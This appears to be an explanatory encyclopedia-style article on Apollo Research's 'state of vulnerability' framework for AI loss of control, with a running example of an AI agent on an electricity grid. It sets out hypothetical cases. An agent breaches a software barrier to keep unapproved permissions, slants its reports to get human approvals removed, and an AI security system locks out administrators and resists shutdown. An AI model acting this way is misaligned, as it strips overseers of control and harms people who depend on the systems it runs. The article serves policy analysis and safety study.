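# Human-led and AI-led pathways to a state of vulnerability to advanced AI

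## What a state of vulnerability is

A state of vulnerability is a condition in which an advanced AI system has, or could independently acquire, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once a catalyst occurs. The catalyst is a failure of the system, in which either its goals depart from what people intended or it malfunctions in a more ordinary way. The term comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published on 24 November 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for deception and for goals their developers did not intend. People can create a state of vulnerability by giving a system the necessary access, or the system can create it by obtaining access that nobody meant it to have.

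The playbook was written for policymakers at a time when the phrase "loss of control" had entered law without an agreed meaning. The phrase appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies.

### Loss of control and its degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report, a review of the research by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats such scenarios as hypothetical and distinguishes them from everyday cases in which an AI system produces something its user did not want. Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Some consider them implausible,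 while others take even human extinction seriously as an outcome.

The EU describes loss of control more broadly. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses the term for the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

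Taken literally, the EU definition covers a coding assistant that edits a file after its user told it to leave the file alone, because the user could not reliably direct it and the wording does not require that control be hard to regain. Elsewhere, the Code of Practice narrows this considerably by classing loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One edited file does neither, so the two definitions probably cover much the same events, although the EU definition depends on whether people can steer a model and the international report's depends on whether they can regain control.

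Even the international report is not quite consistent. Its glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves it unclear whether the definition includes cases where people know how to regain control but could do so only with ruinous losses. The main text includes these cases.

After a review of published scenarios, Apollo Research proposed three degrees:

- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic damage at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
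- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

In the definition of a state of vulnerability, only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control. Their lower limit is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security set in 2011 for cyberattacks on data. The dollar amount is a proxy for both how badly people suffer and how hard the harm is to stop, although either can increase without the other. Apollo Research describes the scheme as approximate.

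### Capability, propensity and access

A system's capability is what it can do at its best, and its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A chatbot that can write abusive text but refuses nearly every request for it has the capability but lacks the propensity.

Both are properties of the system itself. The remaining terms concern its surroundings, which people can change without retraining the system. A deployment context is the use a system is put to, together with the environment it is used in. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets both work in a military environment, but a mistake by the first is a nuisance, while the same mistake by the second could kill people. The second system is in a high-stakes setting, where a failure would do severe harm and could spread faster than people can respond. Apollo Research gives critical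 national infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples of such settings.

An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system, such as internet access. A permission is an authorisation to act through an affordance. Suppose a company's AI assistant can open a social media site and read its posts. The connection to the site is an affordance, but the assistant lacks permission to post if the company has not authorised it to publish anything. An assistant that has permission to post but no connection to the site cannot post either. "Access" is shorthand for a system's resources, affordances and permissions together.

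An assistant can lack permission to post on a site in two senses. Its account may have no posting rights, so the site rejects any attempt. Or the company may have told the assistant not to post, in which case only its compliance prevents it from posting. The first arrangement protects much better against a system that disobeys instructions.

### The parts of the definition

Apollo Research defines a state of vulnerability as one in which "at least one highly advanced AI system has acquired ..." enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions for a single catalyst to trigger bounded or strict loss of control. The term describes the condition of a society rather than a type of machine, because the same model may create the condition in one place and not in another.

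"Has acquired" refers to access that the system already holds, however it gained that access. For example, the exposure is the same whether a grid operator gives an AI system authority to switch power lines on and off or the system gains that authority through its own actions.

"Could independently acquire" refers to access that the system does not have yet but could get without anyone deciding to provide it. An earlier work from the same organisation helps here. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023, divided capabilities into three nested sets:

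- Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.
- Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all.

Their example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability but not a contextual one. A model in storage keeps all its absolute capabilities but can exercise none of them. In these terms, a state of vulnerability depends on reachable capabilities. A company that lists only its system's current connections and authorisations is measuring contextual capabilities and could miss such a state.

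Bengio and colleagues include the same alternative in their account, where loss of control requires that systems be deployed where they "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research was in the international report's writing group.

Sufficient capability is the hardest part to pin down. The abilities that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant include planning and acting over long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight and making working copies of oneself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities but fell short of what loss of control would take. The judgement ages quickly: they also reported that the length of task AI agents can handle on their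 own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. (An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal using tools, with little human input between steps.)

How capable a system has to be must also depend on its access. A system that already runs critical equipment can do great damage without being very resourceful, whereas one confined to a chat window would first have to get out of it. There is therefore no single test score above which a model creates a state of vulnerability.

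The last element of the definition is that the catalyst has not yet occurred, although the access and the capability are in place. The playbook compares the situation to an assembled bomb that nobody has lit.

### Misalignment and pure malfunction

Apollo Research recognises two catalysts, misalignment and pure malfunction, and classes both as malfunctions. A misaligned system has goals, and therefore behaviour, that differ from what its developers or users intended. A pure malfunction is a failure to work as intended that is not caused by misaligned goals.

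Misalignment can arise because developers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Misalignment can also arise when the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still move through the game as skillfully as before, but it used that skill to pursue a goal the researchers had not intended.

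A pure malfunction involves no goal. For example, users of OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that certain rare strings of characters produced bizarre replies. When asked about one such string, a model explained the meaning of the unrelated word "distribute". The string was in the model's vocabulary but had hardly ever appeared in its training data. Nobody could have identified the fault before it occurred. According to Apollo Research, solving misalignment would therefore not remove the danger. Developers would also have to rule out every serious fault over a system's whole working life, including kinds they had never seen.

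It is unclear whether a pure malfunction could cause loss of control. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with systems that use their capabilities "in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight measures", whereas a random fault does not conceal itself or resist being switched off. The better argument for including malfunction is the speed at which it could cause harm. Under the playbook's definition, an event is persistent if people struggle to stop either the system itself or a harmful process it has already started. A fault in software that manages a power grid might set off failures across connected networks that could continue long after an engineer has shut the software down. Pure malfunction is therefore a more convincing catalyst in high-stakes settings than elsewhere, while misalignment could matter in any setting from which a system can extend its reach.

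Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it. Apollo Research treats such misuse as one way misalignment or malfunction might come about, not as a third catalyst.

### What "could" implies

Because the definition says "could", a state of vulnerability can exist before an AI system has used its access, or even obtained it. The condition may therefore be present while every AI system in service works well and nobody has come to harm. Apollo Research calls the situation "suspended" loss of control when a catalyst remains possible but safeguards are holding, or when nothing has yet triggered it. This may look exactly like safety from the outside, and observers cannot distinguish the two by a lack of past incidents.

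Testing only partly shows whether a system could obtain forbidden access. If the system obtains it during a trial, the testers know that it could, but if it doesn't, they learn less, because it may have been unable to or may not have tried. It may also have behaved differently because it was in a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

The word also makes the concept's boundary hard to draw. The more capable a system is, the more access it could obtain from any starting point, and the less it matters what access its operators chose to provide. For a system that could get past any barrier, the condition would depend on capability alone. "Independently" sets some limit, as does Apollo Research's requirement that a catalyst could "realistically" trigger the outcome, but neither provides a way to measure where the boundary lies.

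The playbook also gives no probabilities. Apollo Research considers it likely that society will eventually enter a state of vulnerability unless it manages the pressures towards one, and "highly implausible" that loss of control would then never follow. The playbook lists the likelihood of loss of control among the questions for future research. The missing numbers matter because almost any recurring risk will "eventually" materialise, but a risk with a high annual chance would justify very different precautions from one with a low annual chance. If a catalyst had a constant and independent chance *p* of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For illustration, a *p* of 1% gives about 39% over fifty years, and a *p* of 0.01% gives about 0.5%.

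## The two pathways and how they can combine

Suppose an electricity grid operator buys an AI agent to forecast demand and plan the flow of power. At first the agent only reads measurements and drafts switching plans, and an engineer approves each plan before any power line is switched on or off. A bad switching sequence could cause a regional blackout that spreads to neighbouring networks faster than engineers could stop it, with enough damage to count as bounded loss of control. As long as plans need approval, a faulty one cannot affect the grid by itself. A state of vulnerability exists once the agent can switch lines across the region without approval, or could gain the ability to do so.

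Apollo Research's playbook (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) describes two pathways to such a state, which differ in who is responsible for the increase in vulnerability. On the human-led pathway, people's choices give the system the access that creates the vulnerability. In the grid example, the operator's managers would drop the approvals. On the AI-led pathway, the system obtains access that people did not mean it to have, so the managers would keep the approvals but the agent would bypass them. The agent ends up with the same authority over the grid either way.

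### The human-led pathway

Stix and colleagues give three quite different reasons why people might widen a system's access this far: they hold mistaken assumptions about the system or the threat, they accept more risk to get more use out of the system, or they give in to competitive pressure.

Mistaken assumptions can come from a good record. After a year of sound plans, the managers might conclude that the approvals add nothing. But if that year had no severe storm, they have little evidence about how the agent would plan in the conditions where a bad plan would do most harm. They could also misjudge the threat, even if they are right about the agent. If they have studied how an attacker might misuse the agent, but never how one faulty command would spread through connected networks, they will think regional authority much safer than it is. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper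 *Frontier AI* lists several biases that encourage such mistakes. People tend to over-rely on automated recommendations (automation bias), to favour evidence for what they already believe, and to treat software as though it were a person.

Managers who avoid this mistake may still drop the approvals. An engineer may need several minutes to check a plan, and in a storm those minutes can leave thousands of homes without power. Restrictions that make an agent safer usually make it less useful too, and Stix and colleagues expect the forgone benefit to grow as systems become more capable. If so, even an operator that starts out carefully would give up more and more by keeping its restrictions. Faster switching benefits the operator's own customers, while much of the damage from a spreading failure would fall on people in neighbouring regions. The agent can also gain regional authority gradually.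 It might first be allowed to switch one line in an emergency, and later any line in one district, and each change can look like a small step from what it already does.

Competitive pressure affects even people who judge the risk correctly and would rather not take it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes how companies and governments may delegate more to AI systems than they would otherwise choose, to stay ahead of competitors. Grid operators are mostly regional monopolies, so in this example the pressure would probably be indirect. A regulator might compare their costs, or a government might want new data centres connected sooner than human planners can manage. A manager who resisted could lose the job to someone willing to delegate more. Better information would correct a mistaken assumption, but it would not help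 this manager, who already understands the risk.

### The AI-led pathway

Now suppose that the managers keep every approval. The agent runs on the operator's planning computers, which a software barrier separates from the control room, and the barrier has a flaw. If the agent gets through once, reads some data, and engineers then repair the flaw, it has broken a restriction but gained no lasting authority. If it also obtains an authorisation that still works after the repair, it keeps a permission that the managers never approved, and the operator is then wrong about what its own agent can do.

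Stix and colleagues point out that the resources a system obtains this way can include the means to gain further affordances and permissions, even if what it first obtains may look unimportant.

The UK government named two requirements for a system to actively reduce human control: a disposition to do so and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. The usual argument for the disposition is the instrumental convergence thesis, which does not assume hostility. Many goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system that chooses actions by how well they promote a goal would tend to seek both, almost regardless of the goal. If training has left the grid agent with the goal of minimising outages, it will do better with switching authority, because engineers are slow and sometimes reject its plans. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of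 a hypothetical system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The system has an incentive to make itself hard to switch off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

Some researchers have expressed the argument mathematically, roughly by asking what share of possible goals would be better served by more power. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can bring about three outcomes by giving advice, and twelve, including those three, by switching lines itself. If a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to rank any of the twelve highest, nine goals in twelve (75%) are better served by getting the authority to switch lines, and the other three are served equally well with or without it.

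The result depends heavily on the "equally likely" assumption. Training does not pick goals at random, and the *International AI Safety Report* cautions that some of the key mathematical models wrongly make this kind of assumption for simplicity. These models also rely on a system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in general-purpose models. The toy calculation also leaves out the risk that engineers would notice the attempt and shut the agent down.

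How much use an agent has for power also depends on how far its goal extends. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes narrowly scoped goals from ones that cover long periods and large scales. An agent that aims to minimise outages for as long as the grid exists has a great deal of use for lasting authority over it, while one that aims to recommend a good plan within the next minute has little. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals that broad, and guesses that they will not seek power insatiably.

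### Passive and active loss of control

The UK government contrasted people giving control away with AI systems taking it before Apollo Research did. Its 2023 paper, written to inform discussion at that year's AI Safety Summit and not as policy, named two factors that could contribute to loss of control. People may increasingly hand over important decisions to AI systems and find it harder and harder to take them back, and AI systems may actively seek to increase their own influence.

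The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 made a similar distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust a system so much that they stop checking it. In active scenarios, the system behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Researchers have paid far more attention to the active scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, repeats the distinction but covers only active loss of control that nobody intended.

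It is tempting to read "passive" and "active" as older names for "human-led" and "AI-led", but they classify different things. Apollo Research's pathways describe how a system came by its access, at a point when nobody has yet lost control of anything. "Passive" and "active" describe the loss itself. On the grid, either pathway could end in either kind of loss:

| | Passive loss of control | Active loss of control |
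|---|---|---|
| **Human-led pathway** | Managers drop the approvals. Engineers forget how to run the grid by hand and cannot take the decisions back. | Managers drop the approvals. The agent later uses its authority to prevent engineers from shutting it down. |
| **AI-led pathway** | The agent obtains authority unnoticed. By the time anyone finds out, the grid depends on it. | The agent obtains authority unnoticed and uses it to prevent engineers from shutting it down. |

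The passive outcome of the AI-led pathway is far-fetched but possible. A sudden software fault that makes the agent cut off half the region doesn't fit either pathway well, because the engineers may have been watching closely and the agent has not undermined them.

The schemes also disagree about whether delegation alone can be enough for loss of control. On the older accounts it can, because people who can no longer take decisions back have lost control even if no system ever failed. In Apollo Research's scheme, delegation produces only the precondition, and loss of control still requires misalignment or a pure malfunction.

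### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that delegation could be enough. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, institutions would depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes.

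This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing control. Firms that cede control to AI outcompete firms that insist on strict human oversight. People speed up the process when they stop training for tasks they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to restrain the others can simply move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. By the end, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

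This is the strongest case available for the human-led pathway, because it explains why people might not stop even if they noticed the danger. Whoever stops alone falls behind. The grid operator could also find it hard to stop. After dropping the approvals, it would have little reason to replace its experienced engineers as they retired. The managers would still have the authority to revoke the agent's permissions, but nobody would be left who could run the network without it. The UK government made the general point in 2023 that the cost of reintroducing human control rises as production comes to depend on AI systems.

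The argument fits awkwardly into Apollo Research's scheme, and Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their scope because of its "uncertain nature". In the argument, people end up unable to regain control even though each AI system involved may do exactly what its developers and users intended. There may therefore be no misalignment in the sense that counts as a catalyst, and no pure malfunction. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as related work, is a closer match. It holds that AI-induced harms wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The weakened society resembles a state of vulnerability, and the trigger resembles a catalyst.

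Other researchers do not always distinguish between the two versions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as an erosion that ends in a critical event, but its model includes no such event. The model shows a steady progression from widespread AI use to job losses and then to people being unable to afford basic needs.

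This is a chain of plausible mechanisms, not a measured trend. It also requires AI systems to outcompete people in almost everything institutions need people for. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep much of their influence.

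But some of the effect might appear earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts away from human values, important work could move away from those values even though every team still includes a person.

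### How the pathways combine

Stix and colleagues allow that a system may acquire its access "through humans or independently". Many realistic histories would probably involve some of each.

The simplest combination starts with access that people granted for good reasons and that is harmless in itself. Suppose the managers keep the approvals but let the agent run programs on the planning computers. The agent still cannot switch any lines, but it can now reach the flawed barrier, which it could not have done from a chat window. The UK government expected its two factors to interact in this way, because it will probably be easier for AI systems to gain more control once people have handed over a significant amount. Some affordances are particularly good starting points. Stix and colleagues mention the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which a system could use to allocate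 resources to itself or escalate its own privileges.

In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the managers chose the agent's contextual capabilities and, perhaps without realising it, enlarged its reachable ones. The agent could not have got to the barrier without permission to run programs, and the flaw would have been a routine repair if the agent had stayed within its permissions. According to Bales, even the case for a hostile AI takeover relies partly on the claim that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. Only incident records can show how often agents extend the access they are given.

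A system can also gain access by persuading people to grant it. Suppose the agent emphasizes in its weekly reports the outages that the approvals prolonged and leaves out the bad plans that engineers caught. After reading the reports, the managers sign an order removing the approvals. Stix and colleagues advise anyone who grants affordances or permissions to consider that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

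Strictly by the definitions, the managers' order belongs to the human-led pathway, because they intended to give the agent the authority. But slanted reports led them to that decision. If the reports had been fair and the agent's record good, the same order would have been an ordinary management decision. An investigator who had only the signed order could not tell the two cases apart.

An AI system can gain influence without anyone formally granting it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that a system that can only give advice becomes an actor "at the rate its user stops second-guessing it". That rate depends on the system's own outputs. In the control room, an engineer who has approved 300 good plans in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, and after a year may approve plans at a glance. The system's formal permissions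 have not changed, but the engineer's approval no longer restrains it. A pre-launch assessment that no single plan could do much harm would by then be out of date. Experiments are needed to show how strongly this affects real people.

The combination that is easiest to overlook occurs when the agent becomes more capable without anyone granting it new access or the agent taking any. Suppose that the managers once gave the agent emergency authority over every line in the region, when it could only follow a checklist written by an engineer. That may have been sensible. The supplier then replaces the underlying model every few months. Two years later, the same permission belongs to a system that can plan days ahead, write its own programs and predict how engineers will respond.

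Stix and colleagues argue that every change in a system's capabilities or access changes its risk profile, so society faces a new possibility of loss of control each time. They recommend that operators reassess access at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. An operator that reviews permissions only when somebody requests a new one would never reassess permissions it had already granted.

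### Where the distinction breaks down

It is hard to say who led the grid into a state of vulnerability when a new model began operating under an old permission. The agent did nothing to widen its access, so the AI-led pathway does not apply. The managers granted the access, but it was not dangerous at the time. The supplier's new model made it dangerous, but the supplier decided nothing about the grid. One can still call the case human-led, because people chose to upgrade the model and failed to review the permission. But that stretches "choice" to include an omission by people who may not have known there was anything to decide.

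The two pathways are better understood as types of change in access, whereas a state of vulnerability depends on both access and capability. Stix and colleagues name growing capability as one of two forces that push society towards this state, along with the growing benefits of wide deployment, but neither of their pathways consists of growing capability alone.

The words "could independently acquire" cause a related difficulty, because the state exists before the agent gets through the flawed barrier. The break-in still matters in practice, since it may be the first thing the operator can detect.

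A more serious problem is that the separation between state and catalyst fits the human-led pathway better than the AI-led one. Apollo Research compares the state of vulnerability to an assembled bomb that nobody has lit. This suits the human-led pathway, where managers can give regional authority to an agent that has nothing wrong with it. In the AI-led pathway, an agent that gets round its restrictions is already behaving in a way that people did not intend. If it does so in pursuit of a goal, it is misaligned by the ordinary definition, so the catalyst existed before the state of vulnerability and helped to create it.

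This changes the arithmetic. Leaving safeguards aside, the chance of loss of control by a given route is the chance of reaching the state multiplied by the chance of a catalyst in that state:

P(loss) = P(state) × P(catalyst | state)

For illustration, suppose that the state has a 10% chance of arising and that one agent in ten is misaligned badly enough to cause a disaster in it. If the managers' decision to drop the approvals has nothing to do with whether their agent is misaligned, the chance of loss is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If only badly misaligned agents ever take access that nobody gave them, the chance that the agent is badly misaligned when the state arises this way is close to 100%, and the chance of loss approaches 10%. An AI-led state of vulnerability could therefore be much rarer than a human-led one and still contribute as much risk. However, an operator that catches its agent with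 access nobody gave it has evidence that the agent may be misaligned, which an operator that dropped the approvals voluntarily would not get.

The lower figure of 1% assumes that the catalyst is independent of the state of vulnerability. A gap in time between the state and the loss of control does not make the catalyst independent. Such a gap could arise if an agent got round a restriction for a petty reason, such as finishing a plan on time, and had no goal that would lead it to misuse the grid. A later software fault could then be the catalyst. There could also be a gap if a system is misaligned but has not yet caused a disaster. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that is accumulating resources although no loss of control has occurred, which they class as suspended loss of control.

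### Accounts that start from the whole system of controls

Some safety researchers look for the cause in the whole arrangement rather than in whoever widened the access. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses a method from safety-critical engineering. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) models a system as a set of control loops, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is used to find hazards in those loops. In each loop, a controller issues commands, actuators carry them out and sensors report the result. The loop is safe as long as it keeps the process it controls within certain limits.

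Analysts then look for four kinds of unsafe command. The controller may fail to give a command that the situation requires, give one that it does not require, give it at the wrong time, or maintain it for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be particularly difficult when people supervise AI, because people and AI can work at very different speeds. On the grid, an engineer might have full authority to stop the agent but rely on a screen that refreshes once a minute, while the agent switches lines within a second. The loop can then fail even if the engineer, the screen and the agent are all working as intended.

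This approach handles the case of the old permission and the new model well. Barrett and colleagues include among their causes a control procedure that becomes inadequate because the process it governs has changed. Nobody needs to have led that change. They also trace causes to higher levels, such as regulators who set no safety limits because AI development outpaced them. The label "human-led" fits such a failure only loosely, because it happened far from any decision about this agent's access.

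The method so far covers only part of the problem. Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI. They leave interacting AI agents for future work, do not address alignment, and regard it as an open question whether the framework could apply to systems far more capable than people. When they describe how a catastrophe might begin, they too contrast people who deliberately deploy AI in settings such as power grids with AI that integrates itself into other systems. A regulator who learns that a whole loop failed still has to decide whether to start with the operator's choices or the barriers around the agent.

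*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that much of the literature, including Apollo Research's playbook, discusses losing control without defining control. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, people must be able to choose and revise their goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate goals that agree with the overall ones.

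Any of these can fail without an AI system gaining control. Suppose the grid agent has no switching authority but sends the control room so many plausible but contradictory forecasts that the engineers no longer know what state the network is in. The engineers have lost some of their ability to keep the power on, but the agent has not gained it.

That fairly corrects any account in which people can lose control only if a machine gains it. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a state of vulnerability, because writing forecasts that engineers rely on is itself an affordance. An operator that counts only the switches and passwords an agent has will underestimate what the agent can affect. The definition is also very broad. Chin and colleagues observe that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and that control comes in degrees, so many of these cases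 would fall well short of a catastrophe.

### Whether AI power takes power from people

Bales questions a different step, arguing that people do not necessarily lose power even if AI systems gain a great deal of it. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, so human disempowerment does not follow from it without further premises. An agent with switching authority on the grid, for example, might simply reduce blackouts for everyone.

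Bales examines what those premises would have to be. An AI system might subdue people to use their labour or to remove them as a threat. To do so, it must be strong enough to overpower them yet weak enough to need or fear them, and this "Goldilocks zone" may not exist. Even then, trade could serve the system better than force, since people could retaliate against an attack, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The most radical outcomes also depend on the system having very broad goals. Bales finds the existing arguments for such strong premises speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

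Much of this concerns what happens after a state of vulnerability already exists, but the state is defined by what could happen. Bales concedes that if people hand crucial military and economic systems to many highly capable AIs, which use them to gain wealth, technology and political power, then people are plausibly dominated in a potential sense, even if the AIs never exert control. Motives are also irrelevant when the catalyst is a pure malfunction, because a faulty agent that cuts off a region is not choosing force over trade. And authority over a grid is partly power over people from the start. If the agent can open a line faster than engineers can close it, the engineers no longer have final control over whether the region has electricity, however well the agent normally uses its authority.

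The objection is stronger against the step from the state of vulnerability to loss of control. A misaligned system with a modest goal, or one that gains more from cooperation than from conflict, could hold dangerous access for years and do little harm with it. That would weaken Apollo Research's claim that loss of control is almost certain to follow eventually. The objection is less reassuring if a system's goals require vast amounts of land, energy or materials. As Bales points out, a system that takes the resources people depend on can incapacitate them even if they pose no threat to it and have nothing to offer it.

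## Which pathway published scenarios describe

Most detailed scenarios that researchers have published about losing control of AI begin on the human-led pathway. In these, an electricity company, a government or an AI developer gives a system a great deal of authority because it works well, and the system later uses that authority to gain more or to shut people out. A smaller number begin on the AI-led pathway, with the system breaking out of its restrictions. This split is some evidence of what experts worry about, but the scenarios are few and several come from the same writers.

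### How Apollo Research selected its scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and applied three criteria. A passage had to explain, as a story or a detailed argument, how events led to an outcome. It also had to describe loss of control under at least one of four definitions, from the EU's code of practice, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities. Forty scenarios met both criteria. Of these, 12 also met the third, which required an outcome specific enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate its economic cost.

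Eight of these scenarios are bounded and four are strict. All four strict ones end in human extinction. The bounded ones are two breakdowns of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, an economic collapse, and one case each of cybercrime and mass manipulation.

The 12 scenarios come from only eight works, and two of those works supply half the scenarios. Three are by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, and three are from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023). Two of the *TASRA* scenarios appear to be the best and worst endings of a single story, in which people must agree on how to stop an automated "production web". One ending counts as bounded and the other as strict.

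The cost filter probably favours extinction scenarios, because the cost of losing everything is easy to estimate. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted their sample. The cost of a slow decline in people's influence is much harder to estimate, and they excluded disempowerment from their scope anyway. Yet two of the four extinction entries come from works that treat extinction as one form of disempowerment. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls it "one salient route" to disempowering humans, and Leonard Dung considers it the most likely form. If Stix and colleagues had classed both entries as disempowerment, only two strict scenarios would have remained.

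### One cost estimate for two properties

Stix and colleagues plotted each scenario by its severity and its persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), using economic cost as a proxy for both. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises have found that more severe disasters and longer ones generally cost more. But the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so each has the same dollar figure on both axes.

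Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the chart contains no more information than a ranked list of costs. It cannot distinguish a disaster that does enormous damage in a day and then stops from one that does modest damage for decades. The scale is also logarithmic:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

A cost of $3 billion scores about 64, while a cost of $16.7 trillion, more than 5,000 times as much, scores only about 90.

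In the scenario with the lowest estimated cost, an AI system steals billions of dollars, which Stix and colleagues price at $3 billion. In the next lowest, an email assistant gradually makes much of the population anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. They price this at $6.3 billion, assuming that one in every hundred American adults develops an anxiety disorder. The two scenarios sit close together on the chart, even though victims would try to stop the theft immediately and nobody would know that the email assistant was doing harm. The $6.3 billion is also a yearly cost, so the total over several years would be several times higher.

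All 12 estimates exceed the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small events. That seems right for these 12 scenarios, but 28 others have no estimate.

### Stories that begin with people granting access

*Not Just Superintelligence* (Kalra and Boudreaux, July 2025) argues that AI could be dangerous well before it exceeds human intelligence. One of its scenarios closely resembles the grid operator example. As Stix and colleagues summarise it, US utilities hand much of the control of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems, which turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. When households respond by buying batteries, which raises demand, the systems take control of power generation and slow battery production. By 2028, some of the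 systems block human intervention entirely.

The utilities provide the decisive access when they hand over the grid at the start. The systems then extend that access, since a utility would have no obvious reason to give its grid software influence over battery production. The passage that Stix and colleagues reproduce leaves out how the systems get that influence. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $2.26 trillion, the midpoint of two estimates for a three-month shortfall in the EU and the US. The lower estimate assumes that 5% of electricity demand goes unmet, at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, and the higher assumes 15%, at $15,000.

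In the scenario *CyberChain Reaction*, organisations adopt an AI security system because it greatly reduces incidents, and by 2027 it is running across many sectors. In 2028 it begins to treat human delays as a security risk. It locks administrators out, revokes their privileges and treats attempts to shut it down as threats. Hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI persists in backups and in firmware, the software built into hardware, and recovery is slow.

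People again provide the decisive access, this time through many separate purchases, none of which needs to look reckless. To do its job, a security system must be able to control who can log in, so it may not need any new permission to lock out an administrator. The AI then mostly takes access away from people, which shifts the balance of power as much as a break-in would. An operator that looked only for new permissions on the AI's account could miss this.

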